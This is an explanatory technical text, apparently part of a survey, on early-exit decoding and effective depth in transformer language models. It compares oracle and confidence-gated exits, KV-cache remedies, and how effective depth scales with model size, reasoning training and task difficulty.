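If a prediction has settled by layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the model should be able to produce the token there and skip the other 12 layers. This procedure, called early exit, tests a settling depth in practice. Unlike permanent pruning, it can use a different number of layers for each token. But the rule for when to stop can't use the final prediction, which the model hasn't computed, and computing later tokens may require the outputs of the skipped layers.

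### How an exit works

At one or more intermediate layers, a readout turns the residual stream into a distribution over the next token. The readout is a lens that now produces text, either the model's own output step or a trained version of it. A confidence gate then gives the reading a score $c_l$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. The model emits the reading's top token at the first layer where

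$$c_l \ge \lambda$$

and runs all $L$ layers if no reading passes. The score is often the top token's probability. It can also be the gap between the two highest probabilities, or the number of consecutive layers with the same top token.

The exit rate, the share of tokens that stop early, can be very different from the share of layers skipped. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) added small trained gates to a 32-layer version of DeepSeek R1. While the model processed a prompt, every token exited early, but 95 per cent exited at layer 31. Processing the prompt took only 7.2 per cent less time.

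The gate also adds computation, because scoring a reading usually means multiplying it by the whole output matrix. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that one test takes as much computation as 9.2 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 2.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, whose layers are wider. With a gate halfway up the smaller model's 24 layers, each exit saves 12 layers and each failed test wastes the equivalent of 9.2, so about 43 per cent of tokens have to exit before the gate saves any computation overall. In the larger model, which has 28 layers, about 15 per cent is enough.

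### Oracle exits and usable exits

An oracle exit stops at the first layer whose top token matches the model's final choice. A usable exit has only the readings so far. Suppose a ten-layer model gives these readings for the capital of Australia:

| Layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | the | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
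| Probability | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The oracle stops at layer 5 and saves five layers. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 stops at layer 8 and saves two. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 makes the model stop at layer 4, which saves six layers but gives the wrong city. The tests could also use up the saving. If the model tests every layer and each test takes as much computation as half a layer, stopping at layer 8 requires seven extra tests, which take as much computation as 3.5 layers and save only two.

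The oracle shows how much computation a perfect gate could save with this readout while still producing the same token. The oracle itself saves none, because it has to run all ten layers to determine the final token. An early prediction that matches the final token by chance also counts as a success, because the output is the same.

*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) applied an oracle to Llama 2 chat models not trained to exit early. On translation, summarisation and question answering, the 7B model needed an average of 20.7 to 23.5 of its 32 layers, and the 13B model 23.5 to 25.5 of its 40. A perfect gate would therefore skip 27 to 35 per cent of the smaller model's layers. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) found a similar average, 23.45 layers, for the first Llama 7B on one programming prompt. That model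 needed all 32 layers even to predict the word "for" at the start of a loop, which seems easy.

Usable gates skip far fewer layers than remain after a reading has settled. The table shows the share of layers that remain after each reading tested by Gu and colleagues has settled, and the share that their probability gate skips when set for 95 per cent agreement with the model. They chose the gate's threshold on half of their texts and applied it to the other half.

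| Reading | Settled, SmolLM3 | Skipped, SmolLM3 | Settled, OLMo3 | Skipped, OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LexFrame[0] | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| LexFrame[2] | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The logit lens's probabilities don't reliably indicate whether its top token is right, so the gate can't stop the computation until almost the last layer. The LexFrame savings are hypothetical, but they show that a gate can fail to skip almost half of the skippable layers even when the readings are good.

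### The states that later tokens need

While generating text, a model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. Attention at later positions uses this store, the KV cache, to take information from earlier tokens. If one token exits at layer 14 and the next continues to layer 28, the second token finds no keys or values for the first one in layers 15 to 28. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four remedies:

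| Remedy | What the model does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Runs the skipped layers when a later token needs them | Loses much of the saving |
| Non-increasing depth | Never lets a token go deeper than the one before it | Restricts where tokens can exit |
| State copying | Computes the missing keys and values from the stream at the exit layer | Gives only approximate states |
| Masking | Hides the token from later ones in the layers it skipped | Removes context |

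*FlexEE* (2026) describes a form of copying that takes less computation because it reuses the exit layer's keys and values in the layers above. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues tested this on a small summarisation model in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) and found that it lowered the score for overlap with reference summaries from 38.3 to 23.0. When they instead copied the stream and let each skipped layer compute its own keys and values, the score was 38.2.

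That model had been trained for early exits, and its summaries were short. When Shan and colleagues copied states in Llama models, short outputs remained usable, but long ones became repetitive and did not end. An oracle chose the exit layers, so a poor gate can't explain the failures.

In the layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B, later tokens made little use of what layers in the second half computed. This suggests that approximate states do less harm in those layers than in the first half, so the harm from an early exit probably depends on the exit layer. But the experiments skipped one layer at a time, whereas an early exit skips all the remaining layers, often for many tokens in a row.

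Shen and Zou propose a fifth remedy. After a token exits, it continues through copies of the remaining layers with weights compressed to 4 bits, and these copies fill the cache. On GSM8K, tokens in Llama 3.1 8B switched to the compressed copies after an average of 2.96 of the 32 layers. The model ran 1.78 times as fast and scored 74.4 per cent, compared with 78.2 for the full model. Three layers are not enough on their own, since each token still passes through a version of every layer, but the result shows that the upper layers can process most tokens at low precision.

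### Whether newer models leave less to skip

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), Wei, Du and colleagues argue that recent models are less suited to early exit than older ones. They compared each layer with the final layer using the cosine similarity of the residual streams, the cosine similarity of the logits from the ordinary output step, and the overlap of the top ten tokens. They ran eight models on 100 questions from each of four tests, covering science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Similarity rose early and smoothly in Llama 2 7B, but in Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models it stayed fairly low through most layers and rose sharply near the end.

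In an oracle experiment on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B stopped at the first layer whose similarity to the last layer reached a threshold. With logit similarity, low thresholds skipped many layers but severely reduced accuracy. Raising the threshold restored accuracy but saved little computation. With the other two signals, accuracy held at every threshold, but the model skipped few layers.

Using logit similarity, Wei and colleagues next searched for the largest saving that cost at most five percentage points of accuracy:

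| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the saving is less than a quarter of a layer per token. The paper presents these figures as upper bounds, but they are bounds only for this exit rule. Two sets of logits can be very similar overall and still have different top tokens, so the threshold has to be high. A high threshold also rejects readings whose top token is correct. An oracle that checked the top token would leave the model's answers unchanged, and Shan and colleagues' results suggest that it would skip more than a quarter of Llama 2 7B's layers.

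#### The suitability score

The score in the last column combines similarity with the share of layers left to skip:

$$A_l = \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha} \left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\tilde{S}_l$ is the logit similarity rescaled from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The model's score is the average of $A_l$ over all layers except the last.

This score needs a baseline. If the rescaling turns a cosine of −1 into 0 and the two parts have equal weight, a 32-layer model scores 0.67 when every layer's logits match the final ones and 0.47 when their cosine with the final logits is zero at every layer. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B and Llama 4 Scout score no better than a model with zero cosine similarity. The score also predicts savings poorly. Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B have scores only 0.01 apart, but on MMLU Llama 2 7B skipped 47 times as large a share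 of its layers as Qwen3-8B.

The evidence doesn't support a general decline across generations. The decline is clearest in Llama, where the score fell from 0.52 in Llama 2 7B to 0.46 in Llama 3 8B. In Qwen, the score rose from 0.36 in Qwen2-7B to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 in Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, has the highest score.

Elhoushi and colleagues found independent evidence of the change in Llama. When they applied the output step after layer 16, perplexity on Wikipedia was 1,900 in Llama 2 7B and 110,000 in Llama 3 8B. They suspect that Llama 3's larger amount of training text caused the difference. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the middle layers of Pythia 12B became less similar to the last layer as training continued, and that instruction tuning delayed the rise in similarity in Qwen3-4B.

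Larger models in the same family usually scored higher. The paper also concludes that dense transformers suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models and state space models do. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. A state space model carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. But the comparison used one model of each type, and GPT-OSS-20B, which had the top score, is a mixture-of-experts model.

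All these results depend on the unmodified output step, and a trained readout can change them substantially. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Kaplan found that the ordinary output step gave an acceptable token at most 1.4 per cent of the time. Adding a trained matrix before that step raised the rate to between 61 and 78 per cent. A token counts as acceptable if it is in the smallest set of top tokens that holds 90 per cent of the full model's probability. Low similarity in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that a prediction needs the later layers.

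### Setting the gate for particular questions

Kaplan investigated how much a gate can gain when its operator knows what kinds of questions to expect. The study used seven sets of 60 prompts and three models with trained readouts. For each set, Kaplan chose the lowest threshold at which 90 per cent of early tokens were acceptable, and compared it with a single threshold strict enough for all seven. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with an exit at layer 14 of 28:

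| Prompts | Own threshold | Exit rate, own threshold | Exit rate, shared threshold (0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Customer service | 0.70 | 56.8% | 21.8% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Only the threshold was worth adjusting to the prompts. In a smaller model, one readout trained on three kinds of text performed within about two percentage points of readouts trained on each kind separately. Exiting at an earlier layer gave a larger estimated speed-up but more unacceptable tokens, so the best exit layer depends on how many errors the operator can accept.

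Checking the answers suggests that half the layers are not enough for arithmetic, despite the 96 per cent exit rate. Each of the three models solved all 60 problems in a fresh set when it ran in full. With exits halfway through the layers and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Raising the threshold to 0.85 gave 11, 34 and 40. Both thresholds are far stricter than the 0.30 used to get the 96 per cent figure.

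Kaplan explains that only about five of the 200 tokens in a response carry the answer, so errors in them hardly affect an average over all tokens. The model can also go wrong before it reaches the answer. In one failed solution, Qwen2.5-7B introduced a figure of 1,000 miles that wasn't in the question.

Another experiment shows that wrong tokens can badly degrade later text even when no keys or values are missing. Kaplan made a 24-layer model produce every token from layer 12, so no token needed keys and values from the upper layers. Perplexity still rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text usually broke down after about eight tokens. A confidence gate that used half the full computation gave a perplexity of 3.2, because full passes corrected many of the errors before they could affect later text.

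### Models trained to exit early

Much of the early work used models trained to allow early exits. Schuster and colleagues trained an eight-layer decoder to predict the next token from every layer, with more weight on the later ones. With an oracle choosing when to exit, summarisation needed an average of only 1.53 layers. Their best usable exit rule needed 5.73 layers under a strict limit on how far the output could differ from the full model's, and 2.62 under a looser one.

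LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al.) adds a similar training objective and randomly skips layers during training, the later ones more often. In Llama 2 7B, it lowered perplexity at layer 16 from 1,900 to 8.12, while perplexity at the last layer stayed almost the same (4.32 before and 4.30 after). Both versions have 32 layers, so the training moved usable predictions to an earlier layer. Stopping the trained version at layer 16 therefore doesn't show that the original model had finished its prediction there.

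The training didn't make the upper layers redundant either. On open-ended factual questions, the trained model answered 4 per cent correctly when it stopped at layer 16 and 23 per cent when it ran all its layers. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore also use early exits to draft several tokens, which the remaining layers check together. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. However, the speed-up comes partly from checking tokens in parallel, and every token in the final text has passed through all the layers.

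### What an exit says about effective depth

A successful exit at layer 14 shows that 14 layers and the readout were enough to produce that token from the text so far. The upper layers may still have helped choose the earlier words. The result also applies only to that token. If half the tokens in a 32-layer model exit at layer 16 and the rest need every layer, the average depth is 24, but a model with 24 layers might fail on the half that need all 32.

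A failed exit is harder to interpret. The upper layers may be doing necessary work, but the readout might also be unable to decode the residual stream, the gate might reject a correct token, or exits on earlier tokens might have left poor states in the cache. Replacing the gate with an oracle and computing every cached state in full rules out the last two explanations. Repeating the test with a trained readout then shows whether the original readout was the problem.

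An early exit that fails with a trained matrix might succeed with a more powerful readout. Kaplan replaced the matrix with a small neural network in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the share of acceptable tokens rose only from 63.8 to 64.5 per cent. Kaplan concludes that the missing information isn't available at that depth. But the network reached 95 per cent accuracy on its training examples, so it had largely memorised them, and a network trained on more text might have recovered more.

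## Comparing models of different sizes

A larger model usually has more effective layers than a smaller one, if only because it has more layers in total. Effective depth can appear to grow with model size when researchers report the number of effective layers, but stay roughly constant when they report the effective depth ratio. For example, if a 28-layer model has 20 effective layers and a 64-layer model has 46, the number more than doubles but the ratio barely changes.

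A constant ratio is one of several patterns that could hold across sizes:

| What stays the same | Effective depth, 28 layers | Effective depth, 64 layers | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effective layers | 20 | 46 | 0.71 and 0.72 |
| Number of spare layers | 24 | 60 | 0.86 and 0.94 |
| Number of effective layers | 20 | 20 | 0.71 and 0.31 |

In the second row, the ratio rises even though both models have four spare layers. A reader who sees only the ratios might conclude that the larger model uses its depth better.

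### Twelve models under three rules

Hu and colleagues compared three models at each of four sizes (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The three were a Qwen2.5 base model, an Instruct version trained to follow instructions, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from the base model. They tested the models on HellaSwag, the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and problems from AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students.

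They defined effective depth in three ways. The cosine rule averages the cosine similarities between the residual stream and the attention, MLP and whole-layer outputs, and picks the layer where this average turns from negative to positive. The KL and overlap rules use the logit lens with the same thresholds as before, half the maximum divergence for KL and 0.3 for top-5 overlap.

The table shows the Instruct models on HellaSwag, with ratios in brackets. Hu and colleagues number layers from 0, so the counts here are one higher than their layer numbers.

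| Model | Layers | Cosine rule | KL rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 (0.61) | 22 (0.79) | 24 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 26 (0.93) | 27 (0.96) |
| 14B | 48 | 28 (0.58) | 41 (0.85) | 46 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 44 (0.69) | 61 (0.95) | 62 (0.97) |

The 14B base model has the same three values as its Instruct version. Depending on the rule, 20, 7 or 2 of its 48 layers lie beyond the effective depth, so someone could call 42, 15 or 4 per cent of its layers spare on the same text.

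Effective depth, counted in layers, grows with model size under every rule in the table. As a fraction of total layers, it changes little under the cosine rule and rises unevenly under the KL rule. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of spare layers rises from 11 to 20 under the cosine rule but falls from 6 to 3 under the KL rule and from 4 to 2 under the overlap rule.

The overlap rule gives the greatest depths even though its threshold is low. At a single position, two sets of five tokens exceed an overlap of 0.3 if they share at least two tokens, and the top token need not be one of them. When overlap is averaged over many positions, the mean must exceed 1.5 shared tokens, so complete overlap at 31 per cent of positions and none elsewhere would be enough.

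In the 14B model, the average overlap doesn't pass even this mark until only two layers remain. Those last layers may do essential work, but the logit lens may also be unable to decode the residual stream before those layers. In Kaplan's early-exit experiments, a trained readout made the intermediate layers of a smaller Qwen2.5 model far more readable. A ratio of 0.96 from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a prediction needs 96 per cent of the layers.

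### Depth, width and training change together

Averaging the three tests gives a steadier picture of the Instruct models:

| Model | Cosine ratio | KL ratio | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Hu and colleagues report a mild increase in the lens-based ratios for larger models. Both ratios rise most between the 1.5B and 7B models, which each have 28 layers, so extra depth can't explain that rise. The 7B model's bigger layers, with 28 attention heads each instead of 12, might explain it, or the logit lens might fit that model better. Between the 7B and 32B models, the number of layers more than doubles, but neither ratio changes noticeably.

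The study covers four sizes but only three depths, and the deeper models are also wider, so a comparison that varied only depth could give a different answer. Muhtar and colleagues trained models that differed only in depth, and found that the count rose with depth but the ratio fell. Greater width might offset a similar fall in the Qwen models.

The base models are harder to compare by size because their training also differs. The 1.5B and 7B models are Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B models are general. DeepSeek built its reasoning models from these same base models, so they are suitable for comparing each reasoning model with its base, but the Instruct models are better for comparing sizes.

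One extreme value can also create a trend. On GSM8K, the KL ratios of the reasoning models, from smallest to largest, are 0.07, 0.89, 0.83 and 0.88. A single very high divergence at layer 0 could explain the 0.07, which is the layer 1 result described earlier. Without the smallest model, the ratio does not rise with size.

The cosine rule has a smaller outlier, placing Qwen2.5-Math-7B at layer 11 on GSM8K but at layer 16 on the other two tests. The instability that Hu and colleagues acknowledge therefore extends beyond the two rules that use the logit lens.

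### Which conclusions survive a change of rule

The 48-layer and 64-layer models have more effective layers than the 28-layer models under all three rules, on every test and for every type of model. The ratio of effective layers to total layers doesn't consistently decline with size under any of the rules, so larger models in this family don't leave a steadily growing share of their layers unused.

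Hu and colleagues also conclude that larger models have more ineffective layers, but this conclusion depends on the cosine rule. Averaged over the tests, the number of layers beyond the effective depth rises from 9 in the 1.5B Instruct model to 19 in the 32B one by the cosine rule, but falls from 5 to 4 by the KL rule and from 4 to 3 by the overlap rule.

Hu and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models fail to make full use of their depth. The cosine rule supports this if updates that reinforce the existing stream count as poor use of a layer, but the overlap rule leaves almost no unused depth in the three larger sizes. Layer skipping and residual erasure give some further support, because the influence of layers and of earlier tokens declines in the second half of the models, at a similar relative depth for each size. Integrated gradients, which use derivatives to estimate how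 much each layer's state contributes to the answer, show the same decline. However, Hu and colleagues judged these results from plots and did not calculate effective depths from them.

### Models trained for long reasoning

Hu and colleagues found no sign that the reasoning models use more layers for each token than their base models, even though the reasoning models are much better at difficult problems. The reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

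Their results cover four sizes, three tests and three rules, which gives 36 comparisons between a reasoning model and its base. The reasoning model's effective depth is greater in 10, smaller in 14 and the same in 12. Apart from the layer 1 outlier, no difference exceeds five layers. The direction varies with size. The 7B reasoning model never has a smaller effective depth than its base, and the 14B and 32B reasoning models never have a greater one. The conclusion about reasoning models depends less on the choice of rule than the claims about size do.

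Hu and colleagues suggest that these models gain from reasoning over longer sequences rather than from deeper computation for each token. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it. A 28-layer model that writes two tokens can therefore perform a chain of computation up to 56 layers long, and more tokens allow a longer chain. Effective depth per token does not include the layers added by these further passes.

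DeepSeek made these models by further training existing ones on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The comparison therefore shows that this training hardly changed the measured depth, but not what would happen if a model learned to reason this way from the start.

### Matching the layers of two models

Even if two models have the same effective depth ratio, they may do different things with their layers. Csordás and colleagues compared the contents of the layers directly, using Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, with 48. For every pair of layers they trained a linear map that predicts the larger model's stream from the smaller model's on the same text. With $h_m$ as the smaller model's state, $h'_l$ as the larger model's and $f_{lm}$ as the map, the relative error is

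$$\frac{\|h'_l - f_{lm}(h_m)\|}{\|h'_l\|}$$

Across all pairs of layers, the errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of the small model and layer 24 of the large one, which are both halfway up. We would expect this if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. If it instead performed the smaller model's computation first and then went further, layer 14 of the small model would best match layer 14 of the large one, and the large model's last 20 layers would be hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that performs entirely new computations.

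The maps took 80 GPU-days to train, and Csordás and colleagues note that the result comes from a single pair of models. The diagonal shows only which layers match best, not how well they match. Errors of 0.90 on the diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere would produce the same pattern as errors of 0.1 and 0.5.

A map can miss a new computation and still have a small error. If the larger model's stream has length 100 and a late layer writes a new result of length 5 at right angles to the rest, a map that misses this result entirely has an error of only 0.05. The new result could still decide the next token, as in the earlier example of Monday and Tuesday. A more sensitive test would check whether the maps preserve the larger model's predictions, particularly on questions that the smaller model gets wrong.

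The two ends of the diagonal are also less informative than the middle. Both models start from the same tokens and learn to predict the same kind of text, so their first and last states would correspond even if the layers in between computed the prediction differently.

*Model stitching* comes closer to testing function. It runs the lower layers of one model, applies a linear map to the residual stream, and finishes the computation in the upper layers of another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined smaller and larger language models. The stitched models came close to the larger model's next-token prediction performance but did not match it. The gap could come from computations that only the larger model performs, or from information that a linear map can't transfer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a more general reason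 for caution. It studied simple linear networks and found that two networks can compute different functions even when their states are highly predictable from each other, because later layers can use the same state in different ways.

#### Not every part of the model stretches equally

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar states. Two layers are similar if a text has many of the same neighbours in both. For one article, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

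For every pair of models, layers near the diagonal were more similar on average than other layers. But the band counted as near the diagonal was wide when the models differed greatly in depth. For Mistral 7B, with 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 80, it paired each Mistral layer with 49 Llama layers, including the one with the same number. The test therefore shows that the layers correspond in order, but not whether they match by relative depth or by layer number. A separate comparison found that the best-matching layers were always close to equal relative depth.

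The stretching was uneven. The early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the Llama model corresponded to a few in Mistral. The late layers were all fairly similar to one another. Wolfram and Schein suggest that reading the input takes roughly the first 15 to 20 layers whatever the size of the model, and that smaller models compress the more abstract work in the middle into fewer layers.

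This affects whether to use a count or a ratio. If reading the input ends at layer 16 in both models, the ratio is 0.50 in Mistral and 0.20 in Llama, although the count is the same. A ratio suits the parts of a model that lengthen in proportion to the model's depth, and a count suits the rest. The pattern also depends on the text. The diagonal was much weaker when one model received English passages and another received German translations of them.

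### Why deeper models still predict better

Deeper models tend to perform better, even if they mostly spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues analysed 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted performance even after accounting for the widths of the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. This comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as better training data for the deeper models.

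The formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla models gives an estimate of how much depth contributes to the loss. For a model with width $m$ (the number of entries in the residual stream), $L$ layers and $D$ training tokens, it is

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{m^{0.98}} + \frac{b}{L^{1.2}} + \frac{c}{D^{0.30}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain in an unlimited model and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The formula's average error is 0.4 per cent, and it was equally accurate on results left out of the fit.

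The exponent for depth is the least certain, at 1.2 ± 0.3, partly because the deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, which makes the effects of depth and width hard to separate. Liu and colleagues also tried $L - 2$ in place of $L$, because the first and last layers seem to behave differently from the rest, and got 1.1 ± 0.2. Repeatedly resampling the data gave 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That is surprisingly narrow for the same data and formula, so the wider ranges are safer to rely on. All three estimates are consistent with a depth term inversely proportional to the number of layers.

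Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fixed the exponents for width and depth at 1 and the exponent for data at one third, then refitted the constants. The depth term for Chinchilla became $2.98/L$ nats, which is 0.106 at 28 layers and 0.047 at 64, so the deeper model's loss is about 0.06 nats lower at the same width and data. Under this formula, adding a layer to a 28-layer model lowers the loss by about 0.0037 nats, five times as much as adding one to a 64-layer model. The constant for Pythia was 7.26, more than twice as large, but that estimate used only six models.

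These figures describe models trained at each depth. They don't predict the effect of removing layers from a finished model, because the remaining layers were trained with the removed ones in place.

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) found that extra layers can make predictions worse. Models trained with a width of 512 had losses of 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 64 layers had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.298 for a wider model with 32. Liu and Gore's formula predicts almost no difference between the two larger models, because the wider layers of one offset the extra layers of the other.

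Fahim and Karim attribute the losses to weak training signals in the early layers of deep models. Their evidence is limited because they trained each model only once and used the same peak learning rate for all of them, though deeper models may need a different one. They also give two parameter counts for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion, so it is unclear whether it was smaller or larger than the model that outperformed it. The results give reason to doubt that extra depth helps under every training recipe, but they don't overturn the broader trend in the Chinchilla data.

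### Lowering the loss without adding steps

Liu and colleagues consider three ways a model could use extra layers. It could build new levels of abstraction on top of earlier ones, follow a smooth path in smaller steps, or average the errors of many layers that do similar work. They argue that averaging best explains the inverse relationship between depth and loss.

In an invented model of averaging, each of the $L$ layers reads the same input, makes its own estimate of a token's logit and adds $1/L$ of that estimate to the residual stream. The estimates are right on average but typically off by 1, and their errors are independent. The final logit is therefore typically off by $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is 0.5 with 4 layers and 0.25 with 16. Near the best possible prediction, the excess loss grows with the square of the error, so quadrupling the number of layers reduces the excess loss to a quarter.

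The chain of computation is only one step long at any depth, as with the five independent layers described earlier. The deeper version still makes better predictions.

The model would also produce a constant effective depth ratio. On average, the logit rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. If a prediction counts as settled when the logit reaches 1.5, it settles after 21 layers in a 28-layer model and after 48 in a 64-layer model, a ratio of 0.75 in both cases. Averaging would therefore produce both a growing count and a constant ratio, so they aren't evidence that the deeper model performs a longer computation. Real models are more complicated, since their lens readings often change sharply near the end.

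Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, worked out what happens when the layers' errors are not independent. If the output is the average of $L$ estimates, its expected squared error is

$$C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer, and $C$ measures the error that the layers share. With $A = 1$ and $C = 0.2$, the error is 0.40 for 4 layers, 0.25 for 16 and 0.21 for 64. Adding layers reduces the part of the error that differs between layers, but can't bring the total below 0.2.

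Peng and colleagues tested this in small attention-only models that had to find relevant examples in the input. When the task was to copy the label of one matching example, a single layer of ordinary attention solved it, and more layers didn't help. When the task was to average the labels of the two closest examples, one layer left some error, and the part of it that more layers could reduce fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging helps only if individual layers make different errors. The layers in these models were designed to work in parallel, so the experiments show that averaging can produce the inverse law, but not that it does so in large language models. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs, but the researchers caution that the mechanism may not operate in full-sized models.

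The evidence from real models is less direct. Liu and colleagues found that the average angle by which a middle layer turns the residual stream is roughly inversely proportional to depth in the Pythia models, so each middle layer makes a smaller update in deeper models. Both averaging and a smooth path would produce this. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When all the layers of the larger network had the same weights, its states followed a smooth path, and with enough training the imitators' loss fell in inverse proportion to the cube of their depth. When its layers had independent weights, the loss fell in inverse proportion to depth, as in Chinchilla.

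The exponent isn't conclusive evidence against a smooth path, because networks trained to imitate the smooth network also followed the inverse law when the target predictions were very confident. Liu and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training. Large language models also have to learn many confident predictions, so the same could happen in them. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is further evidence against a smooth path, but the researchers acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same results.

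Averaging also doesn't exclude a chain of several steps. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer, Seattle. Two groups of layers mattered, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier group retrieves information about the Space Needle and the later one extracts the city, with several layers in each group doing similar work. If a deeper model has the same two groups with more layers in each, it can answer more reliably while the chain stays two steps long.

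## Comparing easy and hard tasks

A transformer can't return to an earlier layer while it computes a token. If each step of a problem needs the result of the one before, the model has to perform the later steps in later layers. A model that solves problems step by step should therefore use more layers for harder ones. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this pattern, and Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other methods. Other researchers have found it in particular models and for particular tokens. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define difficulty and whether they measure one token or a whole answer.

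### Two tests that found no adjustment

To compare problems, Csordás and colleagues condense their layer-skipping results into a depth score. If $e_l$ is the size of the effect that skipping layer $l$ has on the updates or predictions at later tokens of the answer, the depth score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If the effects in a four-layer model are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from first layer to last, the score is 2.0. If the order is reversed on a harder problem, the score rises to 3.0.

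They calculated the score for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of graded mathematics problems, and at each number of hops in MQuAKE. A hop is one fact in a chain, so finding the capital of the country where a company is based takes two hops. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in three Qwen 3 models, the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

The score shows where the important layers are, but not how important they are overall. If a harder problem doubled every effect in the four-layer model, the score would still be 2.0. It also measures only effects on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half matter mainly for the current token, so the score would hardly change if a harder problem made the model rely on them more. With 20 examples per level, a small increase would also be easy to miss.

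Hu and colleagues compared effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, using the same twelve models and three rules as in their comparison of sizes. The values were largely consistent across the tests; in Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the overlap rule gave layers 61, 59 and 60. The table shows how many models had a greater or smaller effective depth on AIME, the hardest test, than on HellaSwag, the easiest.

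| Rule | Greater on AIME | Same | Smaller on AIME | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 7 | 5 | 0 | +1.8 layers |
| KL | 6 | 3 | 3 | +0.8 layers |
| Overlap | 1 | 7 | 4 | −0.4 layers |

By the cosine rule, no model has a smaller effective depth on the harder test than on HellaSwag. The slight increase may come from the change of subject, from everyday situations to mathematics, rather than from the difficulty. GSM8K and AIME are both mathematics tests and also differ greatly in difficulty, but the effective depth by the same rule is greater on AIME in only three models, smaller in four and the same in five.

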